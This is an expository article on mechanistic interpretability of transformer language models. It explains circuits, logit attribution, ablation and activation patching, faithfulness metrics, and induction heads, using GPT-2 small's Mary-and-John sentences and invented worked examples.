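# How attention heads and feed-forward layers form circuits for the sub-tasks of next-word prediction

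## Next-word prediction and the idea of a circuit

A language model is a neural network that takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word. Most language models are transformers, which pass the text through a stack of layers and add up what the layers produce. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study a network's internal numbers to try to work out how it arrives at its output. A central proposal in the field is that small groups of a network's parts, called circuits, carry out recognisable steps towards a prediction, such as detecting that a name has come up twice or retrieving a fact about a city.

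The proposal depends on details of the architecture, which are easier to understand by following one sentence through the model. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) uses the unfinished sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Most English speakers would continue with "Mary", and so does GPT-2 small, a model with 124 million parameters that OpenAI released in 2019. Interpretability researchers still use it heavily, mostly because it is small.

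### From tokens to probabilities

A transformer operates on tokens, which can be whole words or pieces of words (*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, 2024). The Mary and John prompt has 14 of them, counting the comma. The model holds a table, the embedding matrix, with one row of numbers for each token in its vocabulary. In GPT-2 small, each row has 768 numbers. The model looks up the row for each token and adds a second vector that encodes the token's place in the sequence. The resulting 14 vectors, one per position, are the starting state of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every later part of the model reads from and adds to.

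GPT-2 small then applies 12 layers in order. Each layer contains 12 attention heads followed by one feed-forward layer, also called a multilayer perceptron (MLP).

Attention heads are the only parts of the model that move information between positions. At a given position, a head computes weights for that position and the earlier ones, then adds a weighted sum of transformed copies of their vectors to the residual stream. It never uses later tokens, which lets a model of this kind (a "decoder-only" transformer) predict text it has not yet seen. The model makes its prediction at the last token, "to", where the vector initially contains no information about Mary, so at least one head has to bring that information over.

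A feed-forward layer works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, applies a nonlinear function to each, and multiplies by a second matrix to get back to the original length. The hidden units in the middle are the layer's neurons. A layer usually has about four times as many neurons as there are numbers in the residual stream.

After the last layer the model takes the vector at the final position, rescales it, and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which has one column per vocabulary token. This gives each candidate token a raw score, its logit. A function called softmax turns the logits $z$ into probabilities:

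$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Adding the same amount to every logit leaves these probabilities unchanged, so a logit has no absolute scale, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*. A logit of 15 means nothing until one knows the others. For this reason circuit studies usually report a logit difference, the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one. It equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities:

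$$z_{\text{Mary}} - z_{\text{John}} = \log \frac{p_{\text{Mary}}}{p_{\text{John}}}$$

Over more than 100,000 sentences of the Mary and John type, Wang and colleagues found a mean logit difference of 3.56 in GPT-2 small, or odds of about 35 to 1 for the right name over the wrong one. The model ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, but gave it an average probability of only 49% because other continuations took up the rest. The logit difference isolates the choice between the two names and doesn't measure whether a name should come next at all.

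### Splitting a logit into contributions

No part of the model overwrites the residual stream. Each one only adds to it. The vector at the final position is therefore a plain sum:

$$x_{\text{final}} = x_0 + \sum_{l}\sum_{h} a_{l,h} + \sum_{l} m_l$$

Here $x_0$ is the starting embedding, $a_{l,h}$ is what head $h$ in layer $l$ added at that position, and $m_l$ is what the feed-forward layer in layer $l$ added. For GPT-2 small, the sum has 157 terms: the embedding, 144 heads and 12 feed-forward layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel, since it does no processing of its own and all the layers interact through it. A component's output stays in the stream for any later component to use, unless another component adds a vector that cancels it.

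Multiplying by the unembedding matrix is linear, so applying it to a sum gives the same result as applying it to each term and adding up. Ignoring the rescaling step for now, each logit therefore splits into one contribution per component. This is called direct logit attribution. To split a logit difference, one takes the dot product of each component's output with the unembedding vector for "Mary" minus the one for "John". This measures how far each output points along the direction that separates the two names.

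A small example with invented numbers shows the calculation. Suppose the residual stream has only two numbers, the unembedding vectors for "Mary" and "John" are (2, 1) and (1, 2), and the model has three components.

| Part | Vector it adds | "Mary" logit | "John" logit | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (1, 1) | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Head A | (3, 0) | 6 | 3 | +3 |
| Head B | (0, 1) | 1 | 2 | −1 |
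| Feed-forward layer | (2, 1) | 5 | 4 | +1 |
| Sum | (6, 3) | 15 | 12 | +3 |

Head A accounts for most of the gap between Mary's score and the other name's, and head B reduces that gap. The feed-forward layer raises both scores considerably but widens the gap only a little, which the "Mary" column alone doesn't show.

The rescaling step prevents the components' contributions from being separated exactly. GPT-2 applies layer normalisation before the unembedding and before each attention or feed-forward layer. This subtracts the vector's mean, divides by its standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift. Every step except the division is fixed and linear, and can be folded into the neighbouring matrices. But the divisor depends on the whole vector, so every component affects how much every other component's output counts.

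The invented model can show how much this matters. Some newer models, Llama 2 among them, use a simpler normalisation that only divides by the root mean square of the entries. For (6, 3) that is about 4.74, so the "Mary" logit becomes 15/4.74, or 3.16, and head A's share of it appears to be 6/4.74, or 1.27. Now delete head A. The vector shrinks to (3, 3), the divisor falls to 3, and the "Mary" logit is 3.00. Removing a part with an apparent contribution of 1.27 has cost the logit 0.16. (The logit difference drops by 0.63 on either calculation, but only because the other contributions to it, −1 and +1, happen to cancel.)

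Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured the size of this error in GPT-2 small. For every head, on 1,000 text sequences, they compared the attributed contribution to the correct token's logit with the change they got by subtracting the head's output from the final vector and renormalising. The two differed by 49% of the average true effect. When they replaced each normalisation with a fixed linear step, briefly retraining the model as they went, the error fell to zero, which confirms that normalisation caused it. Direct logit attribution on an ordinary model is therefore decent for finding candidates but does not reliably measure how much each one contributes.

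Some models use a design called Hyper-Connections, which replaces the single sum with several residual streams and learns how to mix them. *GHC* (2026) reports that several recent large language models have adopted a simplified version. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) notes that most interpretability methods assume one stream and do not carry over naturally to models with several. GPT-2, like most models in the circuit literature, has one stream.

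### From contributions to circuits

Even an exact split would only show which components act on the output directly. It would leave out components that matter by changing what later components do. Ferrando and colleagues make this visible with a stripped-down transformer of two layers, each of which does nothing but apply a fixed linear map to the stream and add the result back. Call the maps A and B. The final vector is then

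$$x + Ax + Bx + BAx$$

Each term is a route from input to output. In the last one, $BAx$, layer B transforms the output of layer A, but direct attribution credits the whole term to B. A real transformer does not expand into such simple terms, because attention weights and neurons are nonlinear, but its later layers depend on earlier ones in the same way. A head in layer 3, for example, may contribute nothing directly to the "Mary" logit and still determine where a head in layer 9 attends.

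Researchers track such dependence by drawing the model as a computational graph. The nodes are the parts that compute something, and an edge runs from one node to another if the first node's output feeds into the second. The graph has no loops because the computation only goes forward. In a transformer, edges can also skip layers. Whatever a head in layer 1 adds is still in the residual stream at layer 10, so that head connects directly to the nodes in layer 10. The graph therefore has many edges. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, count about 32,000 in GPT-2 small.

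Researchers choose how finely to divide the model. A node can be a whole component (an attention head or a feed-forward layer), a single neuron, or one head at one token position. This choice greatly changes the size of the problem. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) studies models with two to four billion parameters, each of which has between 234 and 1,188 components but between 229,376 and 350,208 neurons.

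A circuit is a subgraph of this graph, made up of some of the nodes and the edges between them, that researchers propose is responsible for one behaviour. Its boundary depends on the behaviour, the prompts chosen to represent it and how finely the model is divided into nodes; the weights do not mark it. One head can belong to the circuits for several behaviours. It is hard to define what makes a subgraph "responsible" for a behaviour, and much of the research tries to develop a test for it.

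The idea of a circuit came from work on image recognition. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) examined InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories. The nodes of their circuits were features, meaning directions in the space of neuron activations and often just single neurons, and the edges were the weights between them. In one circuit, a car-detecting neuron in the middle of the network has connections from earlier wheel and window detectors. The weights favour windows at the top of the patch of image the neuron covers and wheels at the bottom. *Zoom In* calls its general claims about circuits speculative, but argues that individual circuits are small enough to be falsifiable, because someone who understands one should be able to predict what will change when they edit its weights.

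Elhage and colleagues extended the programme to language models, starting with transformers that had at most two layers and no feed-forward layers. Not everything carried over from the work on image networks. Networks like InceptionV1 have nothing like an attention head, and the transformer's residual stream has no preferred axes. Rotating the stream, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged, so there is no particular reason for each of the stream's 768 numbers to mean something on its own. Elhage and colleagues acknowledged that they had mostly failed to understand feed-forward layers, which hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters.

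A year later, Wang and colleagues studied GPT-2 small using model components as nodes, which they note is coarser than the definition in *Zoom In*. This is a drawback because a head can add several kinds of information at once, and a circuit diagram that includes the head does not show which of them the behaviour relies on.

### Sub-tasks and sub-goals

A circuit study usually presents both a subgraph and an account of what each part of it does. For the Mary and John sentences, Wang and colleagues begin with a procedure that a person could follow: find all the names so far, discard any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. They then look for heads that perform each step. Such a step is called a sub-task, or sometimes a sub-goal.

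A sub-goal, such as detecting a duplicated name, is a role in the model's computation, though the word can wrongly suggest that the model wants something. In the basic training of a language model, the network receives text from a large collection and assigns probabilities to the next token, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable. The score depends only on that final prediction. The training text has no labels marking names as duplicates, and heads are not rewarded separately for detecting them. If the trained model contains a part that detects duplicates, it is there because those weights improved the final predictions.

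It is also a hypothesis, and the model's answers alone cannot confirm it. A different procedure, which finds the most recent name and outputs the other one, also gives "Mary" on the example sentence and agrees with the first procedure on every sentence of the same form. To tell which one a model uses, researchers have to find the parts involved and check what information those parts carry. Conmy and colleagues treat interpretation as a separate stage, in which researchers form and test hypotheses about the function of each node only after finding a subgraph that matters.

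## Testing which parts matter by changing activations

To find which parts of a model matter for a behaviour, researchers first observe an ordinary run, which quickly gives them a list of candidates. They then intervene by changing an activation (the numbers that a part of the model outputs on a given prompt) and measure the effect on the prediction.

### Observing an ordinary run

Direct logit attribution is a common starting point, because a single run shows how far each component's output points towards "Mary" and away from "John". The logit lens, which the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies a similar projection to the whole residual stream partway through the model. For the vector $h_l$ after layer $l$ it computes

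$$\text{logits}_l = W_U \, \text{norm}(h_l)$$

where $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix and norm is the model's final normalisation. This gives the prediction the model would make if it stopped at layer $l$. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), early layers tend to give diffuse predictions and later layers narrow them towards the final answer, though there are exceptions.

The method assumes that vectors in the middle of the model already have the format the unembedding matrix expects, which holds better in some models than in others. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (2026) notes that Belrose and colleagues found the plain version brittle in some models and introduced the "tuned lens", which adds a learned correction before the projection.

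Researchers also look at attention patterns, the weights a head gives to each earlier position. Wang and colleagues found a few late heads in GPT-2 small that put an average weight of 0.59 on the right name. This is a strong hint that the heads copy the name, but the weights only show where a head takes information from, not what it takes or whether any later part uses it.

All three methods share this weakness. If a part is responsible for a prediction, changing the part's behavior should change the prediction, and an ordinary run cannot test that. For example, "Mary" may be readable from the residual stream after layer 8 even if no later layer uses it. Observation also tends to produce long lists of parts. *Explaining the Explainer* (2026) studied a transformer trained to find formulas that fit data, and found consistently larger circuits with direct logit attribution than by intervening.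 Direct logit attribution also gave no principled cutoff for which parts to include.

### Ablation

The simplest intervention is to remove a part's contribution and measure how much the logit difference falls. Later parts still need some vector in its place, so the researcher has to choose one.

Zero ablation sets a part's output to zero, which removes everything the part contributes, including anything it adds on every prompt. Suppose a head outputs 5.4 when the right name is Mary and 5.0 when it is John. The head conveys the name by varying 0.2 above or below its average of 5.2. Zero ablation removes both this variation and the average, which later layers may rely on. Wang and colleagues say this is probably why zero ablation gave them noisy results.

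Mean ablation replaces the output with its average over a reference set of prompts, 5.2 in this example. This removes information that varies across the set and keeps information that is constant, so the result depends heavily on the choice of prompts. Every sentence of the Mary and John type repeats one name, so an average over such sentences would preserve the information that a name is repeated. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over sentences with three unrelated names. They also took a separate average for each sentence template, which kept the grammatical information at each position.

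Resample ablation replaces a part's output with its output on one other prompt. Like mean ablation, which uses an average over many prompts, it keeps what the prompts have in common and removes what differs. But the replacement is a value the part actually produces, whereas an average may not resemble any of the outputs that went into it. A newer variant, optimal ablation, replaces the output with a learned constant that harms the model's predictions least.

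Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, show that which circuit is correct depends partly on the type of ablation. They used a tiny transformer compiled from a program, so its algorithm was known. At each position, the program outputs the share of characters so far that are "x". One connection in the model carries only the position of each token, which is the same for every input, so resample ablation of that connection changes nothing. Zero ablation, however, destroys information the program needs. An earlier evaluation had treated the connections needed under zero ablation as the correct circuit, so three search methods that used resampling scored lower. When Miller and colleagues used the same type of ablation to search for the circuit and to define the correct one, all three methods recovered it perfectly.

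For the Mary and John task, they suggest zero ablation if the circuit should include whatever makes the model output a name at all, and mean ablation if it should include only what determines which name it outputs.

The choice between zero and mean ablation doesn't always matter much. When Li and Subramani repeated their main experiments on whole components with mean ablation, the drops in accuracy from the two methods correlated at 0.97 across pairs of tasks. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) found a larger effect on a harder problem, identifying GPT-2 small's backup heads (heads that take over when others fail) by ablating one head at a time. The resulting ranking scored 0.60 with zero ablation and 0.75 with mean ablation, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

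### Activation patching

Activation patching makes resampling more precise by pairing each prompt with a near-copy that has a different right answer. The method comes from causal mediation analysis in statistics and also goes by the names causal tracing and interchange intervention. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs:

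1. In the clean run, the model processes the original prompt, here "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the researcher stores its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, it processes the altered prompt, "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", for which the right answer is "John".
3. In the patched run, it processes the corrupted prompt again, but the researcher overwrites one activation with its stored clean value. All later layers then compute their outputs as usual.

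Every run uses the same measure, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". The invented results for one attention head include a fourth run, which patches in the opposite direction.

| Run | Logit difference |
|---|---|
| Clean | 4.0 |
| Corrupted | −3.0 |
| Corrupted prompt, head's output from the clean run | −0.2 |
| Clean prompt, head's output from the corrupted run | 2.6 |

The raw change of 2.8 in the patched run is hard to compare across prompts, so researchers divide it by the whole gap between the clean and corrupted runs:

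$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\text{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}} = \frac{-0.2 - (-3.0)}{4.0 - (-3.0)} = 0.40$$

A score of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it fully restored the clean result. Patching this head alone closes 40% of the gap, although the model still gives "John" a slightly higher probability.

Denoising copies clean activations into a corrupted run to test whether a part is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising copies corrupted activations into a clean run to test whether the part is necessary to keep the behaviour. In the last row of the table, noising the head causes a loss of (4.0 − 2.6)/7.0, or 20% of the gap.

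Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that noising and denoising are not symmetrical. If part C works only when both A and B have the right input, noising either one breaks the behaviour, but denoising A alone has no effect because B is still wrong. If C needs only one of them, denoising either one restores the behaviour, but noising either one has no effect because the other still works. Denoising the invented head recovers 40%, but noising it loses only 20%, as one would expect if another head carried some of the same information. Real models do contain such backups, so a small effect under noising doesn't prove that a part is unused.

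Denoising can also hide the earlier steps of a computation. Heimersheim and Nanda describe an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination and raises the logit of "Prize". If the corrupted prompts are random words, noising shows that the head, the neuron and the embeddings of both words are all necessary. Denoising one part at a time finds only the neuron, because its clean value already contains the result of the earlier steps.

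Researchers repeat the patched run for each part they want to test. For GPT-2 small, testing every attention head takes 144 patched runs per prompt pair, or 2,016 if each head is tested separately at each of the 14 token positions. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend first patching the whole residual stream at each layer and position, then patching single components where this has an effect. In large models, researchers often use gradient-based approximations that score all parts at once.

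### Path patching

When a researcher patches a head, the change reaches every later part that uses the head's output, so the result combines all the routes from that head to the prediction. Path patching changes only what one chosen later part receives from the head and leaves the other routes unchanged.

The two-layer example from Ferrando and colleagues split the final vector into one term per route. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, do something similar for two layers $f_0$ and $f_1$ that need not be linear, by giving each route its own copy of the input:

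$$y = x_0 + f_0(x_1) + f_1\big(x_2 + f_0(x_3)\big)$$

If all four copies are the same prompt, the output is the same as the ordinary model's. To test whether $f_0$ matters because of what it passes to $f_1$, researchers replace only $x_3$ with the corrupted prompt. Ordinary patching of $f_0$ would also change $x_1$. The number of routes grows exponentially with the number of layers, so researchers can test only some of them in a real model.

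Wang and colleagues developed path patching to trace the Mary and John circuit in GPT-2 small. They replaced one head's output with its value on a prompt with three unrelated names and kept the other heads at their original values, so the change could reach a chosen later part of the model, the receiver, only directly or through feed-forward layers. Then they let everything after the receiver run normally and measured the logit difference. They started with the logits as the receiver, used the heads they found as the next receivers, and worked backwards to a circuit of 26 heads.

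Path patching can also distinguish two arrangements that look identical under ordinary patching. In one, head A affects the output only through head B. In the other, A affects the output directly, while B reads from A and strengthens or weakens the signal. Patching the direct path from A to the output has an effect only in the second arrangement.

### Scoring a whole circuit

Once researchers have a candidate circuit, they ablate everything outside it and see how much of the behaviour is left. The usual score is faithfulness, which Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, define as

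$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(G) - m(\varnothing)}$$

$m$ is the average logit difference, $G$ is the full model, $C$ is the model with everything outside the circuit ablated, and $\varnothing$ is the model with everything ablated. With the invented figures above, $m(G)$ is 4.0. If the ablation uses values from the corrupted prompts, $m(\varnothing)$ is −3.0, and a circuit with a logit difference of 3.3 scores 6.3/7.0, or 0.90.

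Some studies leave out the baseline and report $m(C)/m(G)$, which would be 0.83 for the same circuit. The two versions give the same value only if $m(\varnothing)$ is zero or the circuit matches the model exactly, so percentages from different papers may not be comparable.

Faithfulness has no upper or lower limit, although it looks like a proportion. It exceeds 1 when the circuit has a larger logit difference than the full model, usually because the circuit omits parts that lower that difference. If the invented model contains such a head, and leaving it out raises the circuit's result to 5.0, faithfulness is 8.0/7.0, or 1.14. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a score of 3.48 for one circuit in a 70-million-parameter model.

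Faithfulness falls below 0 when the circuit does worse than the fully ablated model. Rai and colleagues tested a circuit for addition in Llama 3.1 8B on a different task, recalling which object is in which box, and its faithfulness was −0.17.

A score close to 1 can therefore be misleading, because a circuit that omits half the helpful heads and all the harmful ones may match the model's logit difference by accident. Heimersheim and Nanda describe this as an unsolved problem. Comparing the full output distributions using Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is a partial remedy. It penalises deviations in either direction, but also measures differences unrelated to the task.

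Faithfulness also doesn't show whether the model depends on the circuit. To test this, *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) ablates the circuit and leaves the rest of the model intact. It measures necessity by dividing the resulting drop in $m$ by the same denominator, $m(G) - m(\varnothing)$.

### How the choices change the answer

The corrupted prompt determines what a patching experiment can find. Patching a part has no effect if it behaves the same way on the clean and corrupted prompts, however important it is. Heimersheim and Nanda list several ways to corrupt a two-name sentence. The clean pattern here is "Mary and John … John".

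| Corrupted prompt | What the experiment traces |
|---|---|
| Mary and John … Mary | Which name is right and where it stands |
| John and Mary … Mary | Which name is right, but not where it stands |
| Mary and John … Anna | Whether a name occurs twice |
| Anna and Tom … Carl | Everything that depends on the names |

Zhang and Nanda saw this effect in GPT-2 small. When they corrupted only the second mention of the repeated name, patching missed most of the three heads that copy the right name to the output. When they corrupted the two earlier names instead, almost every version of the method found all three.

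Zhang and Nanda also compared swapping words with another common corruption, adding random noise to the embeddings of the key words. An influential 2022 study by Meng and colleagues had used noise to argue that GPT-2 XL recalls facts in its early-to-middle feed-forward layers. Zhang and Nanda reproduced that study's clear peak around layer 16 with noise, but the peak was barely visible when they swapped one landmark for another. Noise seems to disrupt the model more broadly. On clean Mary and John prompts, the copying heads gave the right name an average attention weight of 0.58. After a swap, they attended to the other name in the same way, as they should, but under noise they split their attention between the two names, 0.26 to 0.21. Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping words wherever a suitable replacement of the same token length exists, though they don't conclude that results from noise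 are wrong.

The choice of metric can also affect which heads patching finds. GPT-2 small has two heads that lower the score of the right name. Zhang and Nanda missed one of them when they swapped a word in the prompt and used probability as the metric. The model already gave the right name a probability of only 0.03 on the changed prompt, so no patch could lower it by more than that. They found both heads when they used the logit difference instead.

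Accuracy has a different flaw, because it changes only when the model's top answer does. In the invented example, restoring one head raises the logit difference from −3.0 to −0.2, but the top answer stays the same. If restoring a second head then added 0.5, the top answer would change, and the second head would account for all of the change in accuracy.

Most current advice favours the logit difference, but this metric can also be misleading. A patch that damaged the invented model until it had no preference between the names would bring the logit difference from −3.0 to 0, a recovery of 0.43, which is slightly more than the genuine head achieved. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore suggest checking the two logits separately and computing several metrics, which takes almost no extra work once the runs are done.

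For whole circuits, Miller and colleagues identify six choices that define an ablation:

- how finely to divide the model
- whether to ablate nodes, edges or full paths
- what value to put in
- which token positions to change
- whether to destroy the clean signal or restore it
- whether to ablate the circuit or everything else

A comparison of seven well-known studies found that no two had made the same choices about how to ablate. The same researchers then retested the Mary and John circuit, which Wang and colleagues had reported as preserving 87% of the logit difference. Scores were lower with resample ablation than with mean ablation. They were higher when edges were ablated instead of nodes, with a median well above 100% in the version closest to the original hypothesis. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) scored the same set of heads at 0.96 with mean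 ablation, 0.91 with optimal ablation and 0.64 with resample ablation.

Testing edges doesn't always raise the score. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) compares two tests of circuits for copying repeated sequences. One kept only the edges the search had selected, and the other kept every outgoing edge of the selected parts. The looser second test raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. Both groups recommend testing edges if the claim is about edges.

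Even the order of averaging and dividing can change the result. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4.0 and 0.1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 2.0 and 1.0. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's average gives 73%. Taking a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gives 525%, because the second prompt scores 1,000%. Miller and colleagues found single prompts in the Mary and John data with scores in the tens of thousands of percent. They recommend looking at the spread and the worst cases as well as the average.

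Any intervention may also put the model in a state that no real prompt would produce, and the model may then reach the expected answer through a mechanism it doesn't normally use. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of intervention push activations outside their natural range, and that only some of these shifts are harmless.

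Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, measured how often successful interventions depend on later neurons being outside their normal range. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% did. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% in one setting, where they trained the intervention to succeed without using the main directions that carry the signal. This suggests that ordinary patching is safer than patching optimised to produce a result, although their check can miss unnatural combinations of individually normal values.

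Researchers can check whether a patch's effect is just general disruption by comparing it with a patch at a neighbouring token position. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) made this comparison in Gemma 3. The clean and corrupted activations were almost equally similar at both positions, but one patch recovered 24.3% of the model's stated confidence and the other recovered none, so general disruption is unlikely to explain the difference.

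Heimersheim and Nanda advise exploring with small changes to the prompt and, in most cases, with patching rather than zero or mean ablation. To confirm a circuit, they advise using a wide range of prompts that vary everything the hypothesis mentions, and noising all parts outside the circuit. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds two controls: patching in unrelated activations, which should not restore the behaviour, and testing on kinds of prompts that were not used to find the circuit. If an automatic search produced the circuit, Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend repeating the search and keeping only the edges that appear in most runs.

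## What attention heads do: match, copy and suppress

Patching can show that a head matters for a prediction, but not what the head computes, so researchers also study the head's weights. These combine into two matrices. One determines how strongly the head attends to each position, and the other determines what the head adds to the residual stream when it attends there.

### Two matrices per head

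At position $i$, a head multiplies the residual stream vector $x_i$ by a matrix $W_Q$ to get a query. For every position $j$ up to and including $i$, it multiplies $x_j$ by $W_K$ to get a key and by $W_V$ to get a value. The dot product of the query with the key at position $j$ is the attention score for $j$, and softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. The head then takes the weighted sum of the values and multiplies it by $W_O$ to get a vector with the same number of dimensions as $x_i$.

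Elhage and colleagues pointed out that these four matrices only ever act in pairs. With $W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$ and $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$, and leaving out normalisation, biases and a constant that scales the scores, the head computes

$$A_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j\left(x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j\right) \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j$$

The QK matrix sets the attention weights $A_{ij}$, and the OV matrix sets what each attended position contributes. In GPT-2 small both matrices are 768 by 768, but each query, key and value vector has only 64 numbers. A single head can therefore read from and write to only a small part of the residual stream.

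Multiplying the OV matrix by the embedding and unembedding matrices gives a table with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. Each entry shows how much attending to one token raises or lowers the logit of another. If the entries on the diagonal are large and positive, the head copies. For example, attending to "Mary" raises the logit of "Mary". With about 50,000 tokens the table has 2.5 billion entries, so Elhage and colleagues summarised it by its eigenvalues, which are mostly positive for a copying matrix. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model copied. The summary is imperfect, because a matrix with only positive eigenvalues can still lower the logits of some tokens when the head attends to them.

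A head's separate QK and OV matrices also limit what it can express. Suppose a head in a one-layer model helps to complete both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Its QK matrix makes it attend to "keep" from both "in" and "at", and its OV matrix makes both "mind" and "bay" more likely whenever it attends to "keep". The head therefore also makes "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. Elhage and colleagues often found errors of this kind in the weights of one-layer models.

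### How heads combine

A head in a later layer can use what an earlier head wrote in three ways:

- **Through its query.** The earlier head adds information at the current position, which changes what the later head matches.
- **Through its keys.** The earlier head adds information at previous positions, which changes which of them match.
- **Through its values.** The earlier head moves information to a position, and the later head moves it on from there.

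Elhage and colleagues call these Q-, K- and V-composition. Only V-composition can be written as a single combined head, whose attention pattern is the product of the two patterns and whose OV matrix is the product of the two OV matrices. For example, two heads that each attend one token back can together carry information two tokens forward. Q- and K-composition change the attention pattern, which allows more complex matching. In the small two-layer models Elhage and colleagues studied, heads seemed to combine mainly to form induction heads.

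### The induction circuit

Suppose a text contains "Mr Dursley" and, some sentences later, "Mr" again. A head in a one-layer model can raise "Dursley" because it appeared earlier and is a plausible word after "Mr". But it cannot check which word actually followed "Mr" in this text. Two heads in different layers can, as a sequence A B C D A shows:

1. At every position, a previous-token head attends one position back and copies that token's identity into the residual stream. The vector at B now also records that the previous token was A.
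2. At the second A, the induction head forms a query from the current token. Its keys come from the copied information, so the query matches the position whose previous token was A.
3. The induction head attends to that position, and its OV matrix copies the token there, which raises the logit of B.

| Position | Token | Previous token, copied in step 1 | Match with the query "A"? |
|---|---|---|---|
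| 1 | A | none | no |
| 2 | B | A | yes |
| 3 | C | B | no |
| 4 | D | C | no |
| 5 | A | D | no |

This is K-composition, because the previous-token head changes the induction head's keys. Wang and Sato (2025), in *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head*, analyse a construction by Bietti and colleagues that shows what the weights have to contain. Let $e_k$ be the embedding of token $k$ and $P$ the OV matrix of the previous-token head, so that $P e_k$ is the code for "the previous token was $k$". The induction head's key matrix is then a list of pairs:

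$$W_K = \sum_k e_k\,(P e_k)^\top$$

The vector at B is $e_B + P e_A$. If embeddings are random vectors with many dimensions, the dot product of two different ones is close to zero, so multiplying this vector by $W_K$ leaves roughly $e_A$. The query is also roughly $e_A$, so the score is near 1 at B and near 0 elsewhere. With 100 positions, these scores would give B less than 3% of the attention. Multiplying $W_K$ by 8 raises this to about 97%.

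Some models use a different route. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) reports evidence that in GPT-2 an earlier head attends from the second A to the first and copies its position. The induction head then shifts that position forward by one and attends there, which is Q-composition. Because mechanisms differ, the paper defines an induction head by its behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current one ("prefix matching") and raise that token's logit ("copying"). The tokens are random so that the model cannot rely on which words usually go together.

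### Induction heads and in-context learning

In-context learning is a model's use of earlier text in the prompt to improve its later predictions. Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads, including heads that match similar tokens as well as identical ones, might account for most in-context learning in large models. They measured in-context learning as the average loss at the 50th token minus the average loss at the 500th, where loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the actual token.

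The study followed 34 models through training. In models with more than one layer, the gap rose abruptly from under 0.15 to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, then stayed roughly constant. A gap of 0.4 means that, on average, the actual token gets about 1.5 times as much probability late in the text as early on. Induction heads appeared in the same window. One-layer models never formed induction heads or showed much improvement. The changes on individual words were also consistent with induction heads. In the opening of a Harry Potter novel, models became better at finishing "Dursleys" once the name had appeared, and worse at predicting "Potter" after "Mrs", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

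Something else could have caused both changes. For example, models might learn at this point to combine heads in general, and induction heads might be only one result. Olsson and colleagues therefore changed the architecture so that each key could mix in the previous token's key, which lets a single layer perform induction. One-layer models then showed the improvement, and deeper models showed it earlier. They also ablated individual heads and found that, in small models without feed-forward layers, almost all of the measured in-context learning came from induction heads. They considered the ablations only suggestive for small models with feed-forward layers, and did no ablations on their full-scale models.

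The evidence for the large models consists of correlations and examples. In a model with 13 billion parameters, one head that passed the random-token test also attended to the matching word when a sentence was repeated in a second language. Another put about 65% of its attention on earlier examples of the right category in a made-up classification task. These heads can do more than literal copying, but a few examples are not enough to establish how much of the model's in-context learning depends on them.

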